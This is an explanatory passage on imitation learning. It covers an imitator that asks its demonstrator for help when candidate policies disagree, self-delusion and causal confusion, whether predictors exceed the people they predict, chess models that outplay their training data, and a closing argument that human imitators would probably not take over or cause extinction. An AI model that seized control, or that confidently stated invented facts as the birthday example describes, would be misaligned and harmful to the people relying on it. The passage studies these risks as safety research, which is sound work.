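The imitator then ranks the candidate policies by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, which is normally very small. For example, if α = 0.1 and the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the imitator keeps the first two policies. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, and the fourth because 0.02 is less than a tenth of 1. The rule never keeps more than 1/α policies, even from an infinite list.

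The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any kept policy gives it. Unless the kept policies agree exactly, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask. With two kept policies, the chance of asking equals the total variation distance between them:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kept policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second kept policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
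| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The imitator uses the minimum because any of the kept policies could be the true one. As long as the true policy is among them, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action unaided than the agent is to choose it. If any kept policy gives an action zero probability, the imitator won't take that action without asking.

An average has neither property. With equal weights, a mimic that averages the policies would defect 25% of the time, while the agent defects only 10% of the time if the first policy is the true one. The cautious imitator's total is 13%, of which 10 percentage points come from acting alone and 3 from cases where it asks and the agent chooses to defect.

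The method also fixes the problem with handing over to a mimic of tit for tat. With α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps all three candidates: the unconditional cooperator, tit for tat and grim trigger. While the partner cooperates, the candidates agree, so the imitator doesn't ask the agent what to do. When the partner first defects, the unconditional cooperator would cooperate and the other two would defect. The lowest probability that any candidate gives each action is then zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. The agent defects, which rules out the unconditional cooperator. If the partner then cooperates, tit for tat would cooperate and grim trigger would defect, so the imitator asks again. The agent cooperates, which leaves only tit for tat, and the imitator never needs to ask again.

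### How often the imitator asks

Agents that act partly by chance are harder, because no single answer rules a candidate out. Cohen and colleagues prove limits for this general case, assuming that the true policy is among the candidates. Let θₜ be the chance of asking in round t and |A| the number of possible actions. Then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum of the cubes stays finite over an endless run, so the chance of asking has to shrink toward zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. If the chance of asking in round t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,000 times in the first million.

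They also prove that the true policy stays among the kept ones in every round with probability at least 1 − α/w. It drops out only if its weight falls from its initial value w to below α, and the probability that this ever happens is at most α/w when the agent's actions come from that policy.

A designer therefore wants α to be well below w, but a smaller α allows many more requests. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true policy has at least a 99% chance of never dropping out, but the ceiling on the sum of cubes is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. For comparison, the Bayesian bound for the same prior weight is 4.6 nats. Since α has to shrink along with w, the ceiling grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, which is about 10¹²⁰ for a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

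One proposal is to let the agent act alone for a while at the start, which usually raises the weight of the true policy. If each round eliminates about half the remaining weight, 93 rounds are enough to raise the true policy's weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to nearly 0.01. But this works only if the candidate policies behave differently during those rounds, and tit for tat and grim trigger behave identically until the partner defects.

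In practice the imitator may ask far less often than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulate a travel agency where an employee chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible policies. A client quits when the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences.

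In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needs a restaurant in about three-eighths of the rounds, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the rounds that required a decision. If all the policies start with equal weights, the theorem bounds the sum of cubes by about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length anyway. The test was favourable to the imitator because the true policy was on the list and the clients' requests stayed in the same proportions.

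### Unlikely events

Imitation is usually meant to make events unfold as they would have with the agent in charge. The theorems about events also require the assumption of *fairness*, which means that the environment and the agent respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. For example, fairness would fail if a clerk's customers could tell which letters came from a machine and treated those letters differently.

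The imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the agent to take any given action, counting both its own actions and those it asks for. In the example with two kept policies, 13% is 1.3 times 10%. Limiting how often the imitator asks therefore limits how far events can drift from what would happen if the agent were acting. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as the true policy is kept, KL(imitator's histories ‖ agent's histories) grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t rounds, so the average per round goes to zero. The Bayesian bound puts the two distributions in the opposite order. The order here is more useful for safety because this divergence is large when the imitator does things the agent would hardly ever do.

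Their final theorem concerns any event that would have had a small probability p over t rounds with the agent in charge. Let s be the ceiling on the sum of cubes. For very small p, the imitator's probability of causing the event while the true policy is still among the kept ones is at most roughly

t² · s / (ln(1/p))³.

This goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With s = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ and 100 rounds, it falls to 1% only when p is below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore has little practical use for events that are merely rare. It is more useful for events the agent would never cause, because the imitator won't cause them either unless the true policy drops out, which has at most a 1% chance of happening in this example.

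Cohen and colleagues argue that very unlikely events deserve special attention. Raising the chance of an event from one in a billion to 1% should worry people much more than raising it from 1% to 2%, because people already work to keep devastating events very unlikely. Earlier guarantees put a fixed limit on how bad any mistake can be, so they don't reflect this difference.

### If the true policy is missing

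The imitator asks the agent to act when the policies it has kept disagree, so it won't ask if they all make the same wrong prediction. Suppose its only candidates are the biased coins from the earlier example, the agent plays tit for tat, and the partner cooperates 90% of the time. The imitator settles on coins that cooperate about 90% of the time, and then rarely asks. If the partner starts defecting in most rounds, the imitator will still cooperate about 90% of the time. Unlike a predictor that is still watching the agent, it gets almost no new evidence of its mistake, because the agent acts only when asked.

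Cohen and colleagues accept that any model of a real agent will be somewhat wrong. They consider it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too, but they do not prove this.

*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a simpler scheme that is better at catching this type of error. A program answers questions in a person's place by predicting what the person would say. It asks the person a random 1% of the questions, which the predictor can't identify in advance. These random checks would eventually expose the biased-coin model. But the first time something unusual happens, there is a 99% chance that the person isn't asked. A designer could use both methods, asking the person whenever the candidates disagree and also at random.

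### If the agent is unavailable

Both schemes need the agent to stay on call. This is reasonable for a clerk in the next room, who can answer a difficult letter an hour later. It's harder in a moving car, where the person may have to take over within a second. Frequent interruptions are also inconvenient. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoque and colleagues (2021), who grouped the requests into fewer, longer periods but needed more requests in total.

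Christiano's proposal defines a person by a log, and the model of that person is supposed to reflect for centuries after the log ends. The real person can't help at all, because no one could ask them what they would have thought in the two-hundredth year. The definition has to work from the finished log, so both of the mimic's problems after a handover apply in full.

### The cost of the mixture

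The most general mixture, over all programs that could describe a policy, is uncomputable. Cohen and colleagues offer a version restricted to programs that run in linear time, where each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. This imitator is computable in principle but would take far too long to run. Checking all of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years. The travel agency simulation takes little computation only because its twelve features are independent, so the computer can track 36 numbers instead of 531,441.

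These theorems don't directly apply to neural networks, which working imitators generally use, but in some experiments the imitator also asks the demonstrator when models disagree. Cohen and colleagues report that Menda and colleagues (2019) trained an ensemble of imitators and deferred to the demonstrator when its members disagreed enough, which made the imitator more robust. Those experiments used environments that restart. An ensemble is also a weaker safeguard than a list that is sure to contain the true policy, because networks trained on the same log may all make the same wrong guess about a situation missing from the log.

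## The view that an imitator must not learn from its own actions

The case for prediction followed by sampling assumes that the environment responds to the mimic as it would to the agent. This assumption can fail if the agent knows something that the record leaves out. For example, a driver may slow down because of a warning on the radio, but the log contains only camera images and pedal positions.

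### A prize in one of two boxes

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. The modelled agent gets a hint and picks the correct box 90% of the time. The record includes the agent's pick and whether it won, but not the hint. A predictor trained on many such records correctly learns that the agent picks each box half the time and wins 90% of the time.

An imitator without a hint now takes over. It samples from the predictor and happens to pick left. If it treats this pick as it would treat one of the agent's, Bayes' rule gives

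P(prize left | picked left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The correct figure is 0.5, because the imitator's pick was effectively random and unrelated to the prize. It would have been just as confident about the right-hand box if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*. In their version, the expert always picks correctly, so the imitator becomes certain that it will win, whichever box it chooses.

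The false belief also affects later choices. Suppose the prize stays in the same box for many rounds, nobody opens a box until the end, and the agent gets a fresh hint before every pick. An imitator that keeps picking left and counts its picks as evidence goes through these stages:

| Imitator's picks so far | Probability it gives to "prize left" | Chance that it picks left next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.50 |
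| Left | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Left, left | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Left, left, left | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The correct probability is 0.5 in every row. The imitator settles on one box and picks it about 90% of the time, just as an agent with good hints would. Someone who saw only the picks could not tell the imitator from the agent. But the imitator settles on the wrong box half the time, so only 50% of its picks are correct, compared with 90% of the agent's.

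### Scoring hypotheses on the world's responses

In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) explain the remedy with the example of a statistician who fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate a new data set. She would never add the simulated data to the real data, because the simulation only reflects what the model already contained. If the real source then reacts to her simulation by producing new data, she has to take the simulation into account to interpret the reaction. But she still shouldn't count the simulation as evidence for the hypotheses that made it likely.

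The same applies to an imitator's actions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the world's response. The ordinary update and the corrected one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an action the system set itself. The corrected update leaves out P(a | θ), so it scores each hypothesis only on how well it predicted the response. In the box example there is no response until someone opens a box, so the probability stays at 0.5.

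Ortega and Braun's longer paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2010), turns this update into a method for acting in an unknown environment. A designer lists the possible environments and prepares a suitable policy for each. The system weights the environments by how well they have predicted the responses so far. It then draws one at random according to the weights and takes the next action from the matching policy. Ortega and Braun call this the *Bayesian control rule* and prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to the policy for the true environment. Convergence isn't guaranteed otherwise, because a wrong environment loses no weight if it predicts the same responses as the true one in every situation the system's actions lead to.

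Ortega and colleagues later compared the two updates on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best.

If the imitator counts its own picks as evidence, each pick multiplies that arm's odds against any other arm by 6. A failure to pay out divides those odds by 3, so a losing pick doubles the odds in favour of the arm that just lost. The corrected update doesn't count the pick as evidence, so a loss cuts the odds to a third.

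Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds with each update. When the imitator counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it chose the same poor arm 19 times and won 5 times. With the corrected update, it chose the best arm in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the last five of each run. Six runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but they show that an imitator can get stuck despite plenty of contrary evidence.

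### What the record leaves open

To use the corrected update, the designer has to know what causes what. Suppose the agent gets no hint, but an assistant watches it pick and then puts the prize in the chosen box 90% of the time. The records would look the same as before. But an imitator that picks left should now expect the prize on the left with probability 0.9, because its own pick influences where the prize goes. The designer can't tell the two situations apart from the records alone, however many there are.

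With an expert's help, a neural network can learn to make the corrected update without any explicit Bayesian calculation. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, which they call *counterfactual teaching*, only the expert knows the hidden fact during training. The network gives a probability for each action the expert might take, draws an action from those probabilities, and continues from there. The expert then reveals what it would have done at that point, and the network's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. The network's own actions don't help it predict the expert's answers, so it learns to give those actions no weight as evidence.

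The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger helps less as the imitator gets better at predicting the agent. When the agent has hidden information, the bias remains no matter how good the predictor is or how much data it has.

A finished log can't replace the expert. Suppose the agent in a log picks right, but the imitator picks left during training. The rest of the log shows what happened after the agent picked right, so the training run can't continue from it. Switching to a log in which the agent picks left doesn't help, because the prize in that log was probably on the left. The imitator would again learn that picking left is a sign that the prize is there. Ortega and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the logs contained every possible course of events. In 2021 they considered the problem open and argued that solving it requires assumptions about the hidden fact.

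### Letting a coin decide who acts

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes conditions under which an imitator can learn to act like the agent it observes without treating its own actions as evidence. The imitator's hypotheses are programs that generate the whole transcript, including its own part, and shorter programs get more weight. Each program predicts the world's outputs and proposes the imitator's actions, but only the world's outputs change the weights.

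This rule creates a problem when two programs agree about everything the world does but propose different actions for the imitator. If the imitator's actions aren't evidence, there will never be grounds to prefer one program over the other. Ortega and Braun avoided this by preparing a policy for each environment in advance. Ortega's new solution is to randomly mix demonstrations with the imitator's own turns.

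Imagine an office where a clerk and an imitator share the job of answering letters. After each letter arrives, a coin toss decides who writes the reply. Ortega calls this device the *gate*, and his theory distinguishes three kinds of action:

- A *third-party action* is a reply that the clerk writes. The imitator sees it and counts it as evidence.
- A *factual action* is a reply that the imitator writes, which it doesn't count as evidence.
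- A *counterfactual action* is the reply that the clerk would have written to a letter that went to the imitator. Nobody sees it, but it is the standard for judging the imitator's reply.

The imitator must settle how it would answer before it can tell who will write. For each letter, let Δ be the KL divergence of the imitator's distribution of replies from the clerk's, and let ρ be the chance that the imitator writes. The coin toss doesn't affect Δ. On average, then, the letter adds ρΔ to the total divergence on the imitator's letters and (1 − ρ)Δ to the total on the clerk's. Adding up over all letters gives what Ortega calls the *transfer lemma*:

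E[Σ Δ over the imitator's letters] = E[Σ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) · Δ over the clerk's letters].

On the clerk's letters the imitator is only predicting, so the Bayesian mixture bound limits its total divergence there to ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true program. If ρ / (1 − ρ) is never more than r, the imitator's total divergence on its own letters is at most r · ln(1/w), however long the run. For a true program of 100 bits, with w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound works out as follows:

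| Share of replies the imitator writes | r | Bound on total divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 69 nats |
| 9 in 10 | 9 | 624 nats |
| 99 in 100 | 99 | 6,862 nats |

The last row corresponds to the earlier scheme in which a person answers a random 1% of questions.

If the clerk's reply to each letter is fixed, the expected number of letters the imitator answers differently is at most the figure in the table. If the clerk's replies are partly random, the expected number of letters on which the total variation distance exceeds a threshold ε is at most the total divergence divided by 2ε². For ε = 0.1, that is about 3,500 letters when the imitator writes half the replies and 31,000 when it writes nine in ten. In both cases, the imitator makes only finitely many large mistakes in an endless run, but the theorem does not bound when the last one occurs.

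These numbers depend on an unrealistically short program. The program has to generate all the text, including the customers' letters as well as the clerk's replies, and for a real office that would take far more than 100 bits.

The clerk also has to stay available forever, because Ortega's bound requires a minimum chance, such as one in ten, that the clerk writes each reply. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, by contrast, asks for help less and less often. Like the Bayesian bound, Ortega's bound also allows some replies that the clerk would never write, and a single one could be disastrous.

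### When the guarantee fails

Ortega identifies two ways that seeing the clerk's replies can fail to teach the imitator to write its own. One is *selection bias*, where the gate's decision is related to the reply in a way the imitator can't see. Suppose the clerk keeps all the letters from customers he knows personally, and nothing in a letter shows whether he knows the sender. The replies the imitator sees will then be friendlier than the ones it is supposed to match.

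The other is a cue that reveals who will write. If the imitator's letters always arrive on yellow paper, a program that copies the clerk on white paper and writes nonsense on yellow fits the evidence as well as one that copies the clerk on both. Handing over to the imitator after the log is finished is an extreme case. The imitator writes nothing while the log is being made and everything afterward, so ρ goes from 0 to 1 and no finite r exists.

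Under the right conditions, though, Ortega's imitator can learn any computable rule that gives an answer to each prompt, or a probability for each possible answer. Ortega constructs a protocol, with a coin toss before every answer, in which the imitator's total divergence from the rule is finite. Every prompt returns infinitely often, and new prompts keep appearing. After its last large mistake, the imitator therefore answers even new prompts well the first time they appear.

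The rule can differ between types of prompt. Some prompts might describe a decision problem with rewards, for which the rule gives the plan that earns the most reward, while others might call for an apology. In Ortega's theory, maximising reward is therefore one of many behaviours an agent can learn, and doesn't have to be built in.

Like the general Bayesian mixture, the ideal imitator is uncomputable. The result applies equally to harmful and harmless rules. Ortega states that his theorems give no safety guarantee, because they limit only how far the imitator's actions depart from the counterfactual ones, not the consequences of those actions.

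### When hidden information does harm

Some hidden influences on an agent are harmless. Suppose the agent in the box example has no hint and picks left whenever it is in a good mood. The imitator can't see the mood, but it can do just as well by tossing a coin. A hidden influence causes problems when it is a *confounder*, which means that it affects both the agent's choice and what happens next. The hint is a confounder because it connects the agent's pick to the location of the prize. If the imitator could see the hint too, it would learn nothing more about the prize from its own pick, and the ordinary and corrected updates would be the same.

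A diagram of causes and effects can show whether the imitator's inputs are sufficient. The inputs must account for every connection between the agent's action and the result other than the action's own effect. Checking this requires knowing the diagram, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) criticises earlier work for assuming that the imitator is given one.

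A longer history can make up for a missing hint if the world's responses gradually reveal the hidden fact. Suppose the prize stays in one box, and after each pick a light indicates whether the pick was right, but the light is correct only 60% of the time. An imitator that uses the corrected update needs about 27 rounds, on average, to gain as much evidence as one hint gives. An imitator that counts its own picks as evidence needs six lights indicating a wrong pick to outweigh a single pick. If the prize moves to a random box every round, a longer history doesn't help either imitator.

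### Causal confusion

An imitator may rely on the wrong part of its input even when that input includes everything the agent responds to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given a view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other is given only the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network given the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

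High accuracy can hide this mistake. Suppose that in every 100 moments the driver brakes once, for ten moments. The rule "do whatever you did a moment ago" is wrong only when the braking starts and stops, so it is right 98% of the time. But a car that starts out moving and follows this rule will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. They gave some networks the usual input and others the same input plus the previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, these networks predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored worse when they played.

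A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019), which de Haan and colleagues cite, had a similar result. The networks drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and some of them also received the car's past positions:

| | Prediction score (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

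The number of collisions varied widely between runs, but the network with less information did better on all three measures of driving. The identity linking prediction to imitation still holds, because it concerns KL divergence, and a lower divergence doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

Causal confusion resembles self-delusion in that the system treats its own earlier action as a sign of danger. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes both as effects of a hidden confounder, such as a hazard that makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. But the hazard is usually visible through the windshield, so a driving network could learn the right rule from the same input, whereas the imitator in the box example cannot work out the hint.

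Covering the light is an easy remedy, but the designer has to know which input is misleading. Removing past positions also discards useful information about speed and direction. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then look for the subset the expert uses. Thirty input features have about a billion subsets, so their method estimates the value of each feature separately.

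They tried two ways of making the comparison. The first was to ask the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This helped in the two simplest tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it didn't work in the video games. The second was to let the network act on different subsets and compare the rewards it earned. This found the right inputs within tens of trials in the simple tasks and also improved play in the games, but it requires a reward signal, which a record of inputs and outputs doesn't include.

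The problem also occurs outside driving. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. Learning an agent's goals doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems learned rewards from people's comparisons of behaviour. Causal confusion occurred even with large numbers of comparisons.

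### Copying people who know more

Language models are like the imitator without a hint, because the people who wrote their training text often knew things the text doesn't show. Ortega and colleagues treat the words a model writes as actions and the words a user writes as observations. They imagine a fast-food ordering system that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the system agrees, but when asked again it says cheeseburgers. In ordinary text, a statement about a menu usually comes from someone who has read it. A model that treats its own statement the same way will mistake its guess for information about the menu.

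Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the conversation contains enough information to determine the hidden facts. When it doesn't, the difference between the two updates can be large. They also warn about adding a model's output to its own training data, because the model would then learn from its earlier guesses as if they were evidence.

A model can also make unfounded statements before it has generated any text to misinterpret. Suppose that when a text raises the question of a historical figure's birthday, the writer gives a date 98% of the time and admits ignorance 2% of the time, because people who don't know the date seldom write about it. A model with no information about the date minimizes its expected log loss by assigning 2% probability to an admission of ignorance and spreading the other 98% evenly over the days of the year. Sampling from these probabilities produces a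 date 98% of the time, and the date is nearly always wrong. Raising the probability of admitting ignorance to 50% would increase the expected log loss by 0.60 nats per question, so training on such text pushes the model back toward guessing.

If the model treated its own words as interventions, it wouldn't rely on the invented date later in the conversation. But this wouldn't stop it from stating the date, just as the corrected imitator still has to pick a box. Counterfactual teaching by an expert who knows the date wouldn't stop this either, because the expert always answers with a date. To learn when to say "I don't know", the model needs examples from people with no more information than it has, or a training signal other than similarity to what informed people wrote.

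## The view that a predictor is unlike the agent it predicts

The model in the birthday example lacked a fact that the writers knew. A predictor can also fail when the text contains everything it needs, because working out the next word may take far more computation than writing it did. Yudkowsky (2023) concludes in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting people's text is harder than being a person. He therefore thinks it would be surprising if a system trained to predict text ended up thinking as people do. He is arguing against the common belief that a language model can't become more capable than the people whose writing it learned from.

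### Easy to write, hard to predict

Suppose someone picks two large primes, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the two primes. The writer only has to multiply. A predictor reading from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes. With primes of 300 digits each, this is the factoring problem that protects RSA. A predictor that treats all 300-digit primes as equally likely loses about 684 nats on the first prime. One that could factor would lose only 0.69 nats, because either prime could come first. A predictor can therefore keep reducing its log loss by getting better at factoring, long after it has passed the writer's ability.

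Yudkowsky gives other examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. A *hash function* scrambles a text into a short code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a list that gives each code before its text is easy to write and hard to predict. The results section of a scientific paper reports an outcome that the scientists may not have been able to foresee. An author may spend an hour on a verse that a language model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per word. A predictor also has to anticipate which mistakes a particular person will make, and when. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character accurately without being error-prone herself.

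The factoring example depends on the order of the text and on what the writer remembers. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study programs that produce a text one symbol at a time and keep nothing between steps except the text so far. Such a program can't feasibly write a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy, a limit they credit to earlier work by Wu. A human writer, or a program with enough private memory, can avoid the problem by choosing the primes first and remembering them while writing the product. A little memory doesn't help much, since a program without any can closely approximate one with k bits of memory by being about 2ᵏ times larger. Remembering a 300-digit prime takes nearly 1,000 bits. A program can also avoid the problem if it is allowed to write the factors first and then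 insert the product in front of them.

Training for prediction does push a model toward abilities of this kind. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers judges, which are programs of limited size that try to tell real text from generated text by looking at a stretch of k tokens (words or parts of words). If a judge has an advantage a over documents of n tokens, it can be used to reduce the model's KL divergence from the real text by at least a²n/(4k). For an advantage of 0.1, a stretch of 10 tokens and a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.25 nats. So if a slightly larger model can't predict noticeably better, no small judge can be very good at telling the current model's text from real text.

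A program that multiplies two numbers is a small judge that would catch wrong factors. The theorem is still compatible with factoring being hard, because it allows the model's running time to grow exponentially with k. It also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss for its size, which real training may not do.

### What the argument leaves open

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay object that it describes the training task, while its title makes a claim about the trained system. The loss function determines which of two systems scores better, but not how far training will get or how the resulting system will work. Almost any task, including chess, also leaves room to improve beyond human ability. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point using predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input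 and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, people are also the product of a prediction task that no human could perform perfectly.

Two systems can learn from similar tasks and work quite differently, so the comparison with the brain doesn't show that language models think like people. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives some support to Yudkowsky's side by describing how fitting a model to data can produce a program more complex than the process that generated the data. But the difficulty of perfect prediction is weak evidence about systems whose predictions are far from perfect.

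A predictor can also spread its probability over many possible outputs when the correct one is hard to compute. If one page in a million contains a product followed by its 300-digit factors, learning to factor would reduce the average loss by less than 0.001 nats per page. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect language models to learn to factor large numbers. Training is more likely to produce abilities that help on many pages, such as working out who is speaking.

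An imitator, unlike a predictor, often needs only to produce something typical. If someone makes up a word, a predictor has to guess that word, but an imitator can make up its own. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce examples that another can't distinguish from real ones. Such a network could produce a convincing hash and text by choosing the text first. This reply has limits, because Arnon and colleagues' results show that an imitator that writes from left to right without private memory can't produce even a typical line of the prime list.

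Imitating a person in a live situation doesn't require abilities that the person lacks, although predicting a finished text may require abilities that its writer lacked. For example, a clerk asked to factor a 600-digit number can't do it, so an imitator of the clerk doesn't have to either.

### One predictor, several agents

An imitator's behavior also depends on how it chooses outputs from the predictor's probabilities. One that samples from them makes the agent's mistakes as often as the agent does, while one that always picks the most probable output never makes the rare mistakes. For example, an imitator that always guesses "cooperate" for the unsteady tit-for-tat player never defects by mistake.

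Designers can choose anything between these extremes with a setting called *temperature*. In its usual form, the system raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a chess player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of three bad moves 20% of the time:

| Temperature | Best move | Each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
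| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.001 |

A low temperature removes rare behaviour whether or not it is a mistake. A mimic of a poker player who bluffs one time in ten would never bluff, and opponents would soon notice. A low temperature also makes common mistakes more frequent. If 60% of players fall into a certain trap, a mimic that picks the most probable move falls into it every time, rather than the 60% of the time it would if it sampled.

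Picking the most probable next word also doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose a clerk starts 60% of letters with "Thank you" and then grants the request in one of ten equally common wordings. The other 40% are refusals with identical wording. Three agents could use the same predictor of these letters. The first samples each word and refuses 40% of requests. The second picks the most probable word at each step, so it starts with "Thank you" and never refuses. The third picks the most probable whole letter and always refuses, because the refusal has a probability of 40% and each version of the other letter only 6%. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable complete text can be hard even when every next-word probability is easy to compute, so the third agent may be hard to build.

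### Playing better than the players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask whether an imitator can do better than everyone it learned from. They define *transcendence* as scoring higher on average than the best of the experts who produced the training data.

A model trained to imitate several experts provably can't outscore the best of them by plain sampling if every expert is equally likely to answer each question. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores. Sampling at a low temperature can outscore the best expert, because it acts as a majority vote. Suppose two experts choose among ten answers, and each is always right in one field and guesses at random in the other. On an even mix of questions, each expert scores 55%, and so does a model that samples plainly. But in each field the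 model gives the right answer a probability of 55% and each wrong answer only 5%, so a model that picks the most probable answer is always right.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess server. The full data set had about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. (A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%.) The models received the games only as written lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board.

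Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weaker players make different blunders at critical moments, and a majority vote cancels them out.

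Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players vary less in their choices. A player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not differ from a 2000 player in only that way. The variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose, in positions common enough to compare, but the explanation is tentative because there were only three models. Zhang and colleagues also stress that they saw the models only remove errors, and found no evidence of new ideas beyond the reach of human experts.

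Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied other ways for a model to surpass its sources. They invented a large collection of facts, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In one experiment, each expert got 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes. With 100 experts, a model that chose the most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1 instead, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

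A vote doesn't help if most people share the same misconception, but the model can still learn from specialists if they write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text about their own field. A model that samples will be right 90% of the time in both fields, while either expert alone would average 50%. Low temperature isn't necessary, because the experts no longer answer every question equally often. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

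Combining facts known to different experts was harder. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born. The model had to name the birthplace of the company's founder. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple method based on which words occur together. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step first.

All these results depend on a designer who wants the best answer, but other designers want to keep the agent's mistakes. *Chessformer* (2026) includes models trained to predict human moves, with training games balanced across 22 rating bands from below 600 to above 2600 so that games by weaker players don't dominate. A model that imitates a 1000-rated player for teaching fails if it plays like a 1500-rated one.

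### Whether an imitator of people could be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, but an advanced imitator would probably imitate well. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem supports a version of this claim for an imitator that can ask for help.

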